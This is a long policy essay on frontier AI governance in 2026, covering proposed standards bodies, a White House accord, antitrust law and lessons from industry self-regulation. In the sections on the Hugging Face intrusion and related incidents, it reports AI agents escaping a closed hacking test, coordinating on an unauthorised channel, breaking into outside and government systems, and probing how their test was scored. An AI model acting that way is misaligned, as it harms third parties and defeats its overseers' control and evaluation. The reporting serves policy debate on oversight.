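In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a frontier model, though it had no set procedure for doing so. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, and researchers at Amazon got past one of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they did this simply by asking the model to read a program's code and fix the flaws. The model found security holes and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

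Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then put Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, under export controls, a legal tool designed for physical goods. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. TechCentral reports that the company restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation with no rules or established procedure.

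Officials improvised again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They admitted privately that they could not leave the companies entirely alone, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

### Hassabis's plan for a body like FINRA

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent procedure in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for a US standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by the firms it regulates, but SiliconANGLE notes that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

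Hassabis wanted most of the new body's money to come from industry too. It would need a lot to hire people whom AI companies also want and to pay for the computing power to test very large models. He proposed a board with an independent majority to keep the companies from controlling the body. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in mind for some of the seats. Industry, the government and open-source developers would also have seats.

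Under this plan, a company could give the body a model up to 30 days before release. The body would use benchmarks to decide whether the model counted as frontier, and start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. It would then test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived its testers or tried to get around safety measures. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* adds that the body would update its benchmarks regularly and that outside experts would help design new tests.

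At first companies would submit models voluntarily, so a company whose model did badly could presumably still release it on 1 October. Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would cover foreign models and open ones, whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download.

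A private body cannot ban a product, so the second stage would need a law, or an agency with the power to enforce the results. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body, and explains that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise it. But the SEC's expertise is in securities, and it would be judging whether other people had properly tested a model for biological risks.

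Under the plan, companies with frontier models would also have a duty to help fix vulnerabilities found after release. Hassabis encouraged them to publish descriptions of their models, improve their own security and pay for safety research. He told Axios that companies would want the frontier label as "a prestige kind of asset". But prestige gives a company little reason to take part if it expects to fail.

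Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded warmly. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, was more sceptical. According to TechCentral, he argued that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel banking committee, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and said that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion". Hassabis also didn't explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. This matters most for open models, which nobody can recall once the weights are published.

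### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to have the power from the start to block unsafe models. According to TechCentral, he argued in a June essay for a federal agency with that statutory authority, like the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios found that he, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones.

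From its first day of operation, Amodei's agency could stop a release by a company that refused to cooperate. Hassabis's body would have to rely on persuasion until the government made its tests compulsory, and a company that disliked the tests could lobby to delay that step. But only Congress could give an agency such powers, while companies could set up a voluntary body within months, and Hassabis wanted his to be running before the end of 2026.

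Neither man could count on support from the White House. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

When Hassabis published his essay, the public did not yet know about the most serious incident of the summer. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code for other developers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and they were supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

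Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. OpenAI had therefore lost control of the agents during an exercise meant to measure how dangerous they were.

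Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in the same summer, OpenAI's models also got into computer systems controlled by the governments of Australia and Canada.

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, as Axios reported in August, began rewriting its safety rules. It also faced a class action in California. The plaintiffs claim that the intrusion broke the state's computer fraud law, and that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. In September The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the attack. Duball describes both developments in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and adds that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors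 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

On 12 September Amodei published a second essay, calling on the industry to slow down. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, and Hassabis said this was why he had proposed a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible.

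### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Most of what is known about the design comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Hassabis's plan included government oversight, which FINRA also has, but the companies would set up SAFA without it.

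The companies had wanted federal oversight and had reason to think they might get it. In early August, officials met the main developers at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from companies that had less say in the outcome. The White House also considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create one.

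According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the order stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. All of these claims come from the same unnamed sources.

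According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The third task might have made it harder for Anthropic to change its policy in February. If SAFA had turned the pause pledge into a common standard, Anthropic would have had to persuade its rivals to change the standard or leave SAFA. But the same companies would have controlled the standard, and they might all have wanted to drop it.

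The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group think the center has too few resources for models that are becoming harder to test, and want SAFA to add more tests. The group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

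Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating, but Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel", an objection that also raises questions of competition law.

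Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. If a member hid an incident like the one at Hugging Face, SAFA might have a rule requiring the company to report it but no power to fine, suspend or publicly name the company.

The list of possible leaders included Krishnan and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though the group had not approached everyone on it. Independent experts may be hard to find, as two candidates for scientific adviser, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, illustrate. Both know the subject well, and Barnes founded METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents. But Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which would tie him to a company under evaluation, and he advises the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose work SAFA might duplicate.

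The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

### Four promises at the White House

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had reportedly helped stop the executive order. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, although its chief executive, Nadella, attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

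The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. According to an analysis in National Law Review, it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and sets up no system for certifying compliance.

The signatories first promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", evidently a response to the summer's incidents. The signatories did not agree on how much risk is acceptable, or on when a company should stop training or withhold a model.

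Second, the signatories promised an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. They did not say whom the team should answer to, or whether it could delay a release the rest of the company wanted.

Each company also promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord has no rules on who qualifies, what the auditor should test or what counts as independent. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that tends to make inspectors lenient in other industries. The companies also don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take their word that they passed.

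Finally, an independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure managers dealt with any problems. This could matter because directors can overrule an executive who is in a hurry to release a model. But the signatories did not agree on what a committee must do when an auditor finds something serious, so it could accept the managers' assurances and let the release go ahead without breaking the accord.

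The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

The government has since added dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December its members met the signatories. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

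This order is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The White House statement, as Reuters quotes it, also leaves unclear whether the companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write its own. Still, now that the accord has dates, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Amodei's proposal | SAFA, as reported | White House accord |
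|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be in charge | A mostly independent board under federal oversight | A federal agency | Not settled, but no government oversight | Each company and its board |
| Power to stop a release | None at first, later in the US market | Yes | Not settled | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Basis for SAFA | Not adopted | In preparation | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December |

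In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, also joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

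### Duties that companies cannot withdraw

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

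New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Europe, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The New York fine alone would have little effect on a company that size, but the reporting requirement might affect it more.

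California has begun to fill one of the gaps in the White House accord with two laws, signed in 2026, on those who check AI companies. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, require independent tests throughout a model's development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to pass most of these recommendations before they became binding.

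Australia acted after one of OpenAI's agents got into a government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. An official review found 18 things to improve, and the government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. On 10 November it announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six planned duties. Frontier companies would have to:

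- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish their safety frameworks
- adapt as the standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government had not yet decided how to treat companies that report their own mistakes. A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on using information against the company that volunteered it, to encourage early reporting, but the announcement did not mention such limits. It also did not include a draft bill, a starting date, the size of the penalties or a definition of a frontier company.

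## Antitrust law and the objection to private rulemaking

Unlike Australia's planned duties, which would come from an elected parliament, SAFA's standards would come from three companies, and some of their competitors might have to follow them. Critics object more to the companies writing safety rules than to the rules themselves. US antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, supports part of their objection.

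### Who should write the rules

A standard for releasing AI models affects what the public can use, how much risk people face and which companies can afford to compete. In a democracy, people normally settle such questions through representatives they can vote out. The public would have no vote on a private standards body, and companies on its board could profit from a decision that kept a rival off the market.

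A rule can exclude competitors by being too expensive to follow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burden of the regulation Amodei wants. A rule can also require something that some competitors cannot do at any price. Suppose a standard requires developers to be able to switch off a model within an hour of finding a dangerous flaw. A company that runs the model on its own computers can comply, but a developer that has published the model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies. The rule might be a sensible precaution, but it would also remove some of the cheapest competitors of the companies that wrote it.

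In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find that a few firms dominate several layers of the AI industry. They argue that an unregulated oligopoly harms the economy, national security and politics, and that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust lawsuits afterwards. They therefore want the state to regulate AI companies.

Critics became more suspicious when AI companies sought protection from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel (Clubic, *Les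 géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*).

### The case for letting companies coordinate

The companies have expertise that governments lack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, says that people able to test frontier models properly are scarce and increasingly work in the private sector. Without their help, officials would probably set some technical thresholds badly.

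Competition can also push each company to take risks it would rather avoid. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that each developer may think it is more careful than its rivals and so conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause some training for six months, but none paused. Felstead thinks no company could be confident that the others would follow if it did.

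David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic. This could be true over a long enough period, since a disaster might lead governments to ban products that a short delay would have made safe. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, also disputes the critics' premise, arguing that the AI market still has new entrants, rivalry and rapid change.

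These are good arguments for a common rule, but they do not show that the companies should control it. An agency can consult experts without giving their employers a vote, and a law would stop a careful company from losing business to a careless one. The better argument for private rulemaking is that the companies can adopt rules without waiting for Congress.

Zuckerberg, who opposes industry-wide coordination, argues that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, as it did on Hugging Face.

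### How the Supreme Court treats joint standards

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means they will not consider a justification. These include price-fixing and agreements among rivals simply to limit output.

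Courts usually judge joint technical standards under the rule of reason, because such standards can help buyers compare products and use them together. Five Supreme Court decisions show when an industry body can still face antitrust liability.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned two Texas securities firms that used private telephone wires to trade with members of the exchange. The exchange ordered its members to cut the connections and refused to tell the firms why. The Court said this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Federal securities law gave the exchange some authority to regulate its members' dealings, but the exchange still had to give the firms notice, reasons and a chance to reply.

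In 1985 the Court limited that ruling in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, which involved a shop expelled from a buying cooperative without a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. It would apply the per se rule only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed in order to compete.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for restricting price competition. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Engineers could still agree on how to calculate a safe load for a bridge, but they could not agree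 to ban price competition on the ground that it was dangerous.

Before *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel had developed a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading supplier of such devices sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft an enquiry to the society, and the committee's chairman replied with a letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The supplier's sales staff then used the letter to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the executive and the chairman, both volunteers, had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved their scheme.

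*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that published the code and attend its meeting, and they won the vote 394 to 390. The steel companies argued that they were trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. The Court disagreed because they had packed a private association whose members had economic interests in the outcome. It thought private standards could benefit competition if they rested on expert judgement and the procedure kept interested members from biasing the result.

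### A test, an expulsion and a delay

Suppose four large developers set up a Model Safety Board. Publishing a voluntary test of whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus would carry little antitrust risk. But if an employee of one member issued an official "clarification" that a rival's product was unsafe, the board could be liable, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers was. A member would also risk liability if it packed a meeting with its own recruits to adopt a test that only rivals would fail.

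A test can restrict competition by discouraging members from being safer than it requires. Clubic describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The Model Safety Board should therefore state that its test is a minimum and that any member may do more.

Next, the board expels a smaller member for publishing the weights of a model that failed the test. If membership only signals good standing, the expelled company will probably struggle to show an antitrust violation. But if cloud providers and insurers deal only with members, expulsion could put it out of business, and a court would examine the board's motives and procedure much more closely. The sanction therefore carries more legal risk the more effective it is. Giving the company notice, a hearing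 and written reasons would help the board's defence, but would not justify an expulsion meant to remove a competitor.

Finally, the four developers agree that none of them will release a more capable model for three months. This is the board's riskiest decision under antitrust law, because competitors are agreeing to hold back their products. A court might treat it as a per se violation. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would face the precedent set by the engineers' failed defence.

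Felstead discusses a more detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low, but any company can continue its work. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back its rivals' products. A formal agreement among all the companies is the riskiest version. Commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

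Lawyers suggest designing and describing the cooperation as joint safety work rather than a slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow development with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by talking about slowing down. He thought they could have emphasised common safety procedures and treated later releases as a consequence. This would help only if the companies actually chose their own release dates.

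### The lawsuit over Amodei's essay

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down on its own. They argue that competitors cannot "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

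The plaintiffs rely heavily on the other executives' public support for Amodei on the day he published his essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. These statements show that executives favoured a slowdown, but the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to one.

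Even a weak claim can deter cooperation, because a successful antitrust plaintiff collects three times the damage. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that an illegal three-month delay made the service worth 5% less. The damage is 5% of $600 million, or $30 million, and the award is $90 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole sum. (The figures are invented.)

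### Whether the companies need an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and said OpenAI did not think they needed a waiver.

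Antitrust officials from both parties have mostly taken OpenAI's side on this point. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the division in September, offered to meet any frontier company with a specific concern. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But guidance controls only what the agencies choose to enforce, according to Mondaq, so private plaintiffs could still sue.

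Companies also lack general guidance. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the 2000 federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article from July 2026, reports that the antitrust agencies had asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity offers some reassurance about sharing technical information on threats. It would cover a warning about a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards more easily than a discussion of release dates.

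The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, reports the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh a gain in safety against a loss of competition, given the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. If that expert is right, guidance could protect joint testing but perhaps not an agreement to delay.

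U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. It would let companies agree to limit the development or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and how far the restriction went, but they would not need its permission.

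Companies that relied on this exemption in court would have to prove they acted in good faith. The attorney general could also seek to stop a delay that would probably increase the risks overall. The bill would keep the companies' notices from the public by treating them as voluntarily shared information, the category that protects INPO's reports. Four companies could then hold back products that millions of people use and not tell the public what danger they feared.

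### Why FINRA has more power

Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to FINRA, so a broker that dislikes its rules cannot leave and stay in business. This arrangement goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers regulate their members under SEC supervision. FINRA can fine or expel its members. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect and can change them.

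A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Government supervision also reduces the antitrust problem, because courts have sometimes held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the two conflict. SAFA, as planned, has no statute or supervising agency, so it could not claim that protection.

Giving a private body public power raises a constitutional problem, however. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give federal power to a private organisation unless a public agency keeps control. FINRA was trying to expel a broker, Alpine, through a fast-track procedure. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit blocked the expulsion until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official had considered its case. The ruling was preliminary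 and let FINRA's own proceedings continue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

Appeals courts have disagreed about similar powers in horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorised a private body to write and enforce safety rules for the sport under the FTC's supervision. One appeals court held in 2024 that the body's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, while two others upheld the law. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court approved a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company helps a federal agency, because the agency makes the final decisions. The Court then set aside all three horse-racing rulings and told the lower courts to reconsider them. Those orders left open how much enforcement power a private body may have.

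If Congress gave an AI body power to ban a release, the Alpine ruling suggests an agency should review the ban before it takes effect. This review could be too slow for a model already doing damage, so the agency would probably need its own emergency power.

### What would make an AI body accountable

Each of the main proposals would remove some of the companies' control, but would leave a different weakness.

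| Remedy | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board majority | Companies cannot outvote everyone else | Directors may still depend on industry money and information |
| Open membership | Small and open-model developers get a say | A rich member can recruit allies before a vote |
| Published findings | Outsiders can judge the tests and the companies | Publication alone cannot stop a release |
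| Appeals | A company can challenge an unfair decision | The public cannot challenge a lenient one |
| Government approval of rules | A public authority answers for the standard | Officials may approve whatever the industry sends them |
| FTC action over broken promises | A company risks a lawsuit if it deceives the public | A company can avoid the risk by promising little |

FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that shift the board's priorities. Under its proposal, AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would fund the people who define "safe". Companies would then find it harder to threaten the budget of a body that wrote strict rules. The body would still need guaranteed access to models, because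 companies now grant access at their own discretion and under confidentiality agreements.

Publication also has limits, because a report explaining how a model helped testers design a weapon could help an attacker, and some findings might be state secrets. The body could publish whether a model passed, what kind of danger it found, and whether the company released the model anyway. It could give the technical details only to an agency. Outsiders would then know whom to question, but they could not check the test itself.

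Appeals usually protect the company being judged. To protect the public as well, the rules could let an outside expert or a state attorney general request a review when the body passes a questionable model. Requiring government approval of the body's rules would also help protect the public, provided the agency had to publish each proposed rule and answer objections. An agency with few AI specialists might still defer to the companies, so it would need its own testers.

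The FTC could act without a new AI law, because it already has power over deceptive business practices. If a company secretly skipped outside testing for one frontier model while telling customers it had submitted them all, the FTC could sue. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that openly changed its policy before acting, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

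## Which conditions for effective self-regulation hold in frontier AI

Independent directors, appeals and published findings can make a safety body fairer, but whether its members behave more safely depends partly on the industry. Chemical manufacturers and offshore oil companies both attempted self-regulation years after INPO began, and their experience helps to separate what INPO did from the conditions that let it work.

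### Responsible Care before and after outside checks

Responsible Care's six codes listed more than 100 management practices for US chemical companies, from emergency planning to dealings with customers. The codes prescribed activities rather than results, so a company could satisfy the duty to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the grades to the trade association.

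King and Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these plants. Only 130 took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate for a typical plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year. A plant that emitted more than the estimate got a bad score, even if it emitted less than a large, well-run plant.

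The programme attracted dirtier firms, but also large firms, well-known firms and firms that made little besides chemicals. In the main comparison, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, based on the few firms that joined or left during the period, showed no significant effect in either direction. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership did harm, though they are more confident that it did no good.

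After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. The programme could still easily have looked successful, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. One innocent explanation for the difference between members and non-members is that members had reported their emissions more fully at the start, so they were cleaner than they looked and had fewer easy improvements left to make.

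Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's vice-president, Yosie, answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also needed outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

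Studies give little sign that third-party certification reduced accidents or emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members' plants with others before and after the programme introduced certification, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) likewise found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. Certification may still have had a modest effect that the studies missed, especially on accidents, which are rare. But at least one of the studies would probably have detected a large effect.

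The evidence on accidents before certification is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Firms that join may differ from those that don't, so to isolate the effect of membership they used regulators' pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join. This method works only if that pressure did not itself make plants safer. When they instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

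The same researchers found the opposite for pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over the same years and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution intensity by about 15%. The two findings are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so managers had more reason to use the programme's advice on preventing explosions. A voluntary AI code might likewise do more to prevent failures that cost the developer money than failures that injure outsiders.

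### What the oil industry built after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated it blamed both government and industry. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the responsible agency lacked the resources, expertise and rules to make drilling safe. Petroleum News adds that the commission compared US waters unfavourably with European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so a company's conduct apparently depended on who regulated it.

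The commission recommended an independent safety agency, supplemented by an industry institute modelled on INPO. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also likened the challenges facing offshore drillers to those that nuclear companies had already tackled, but noted significant differences between the industries.

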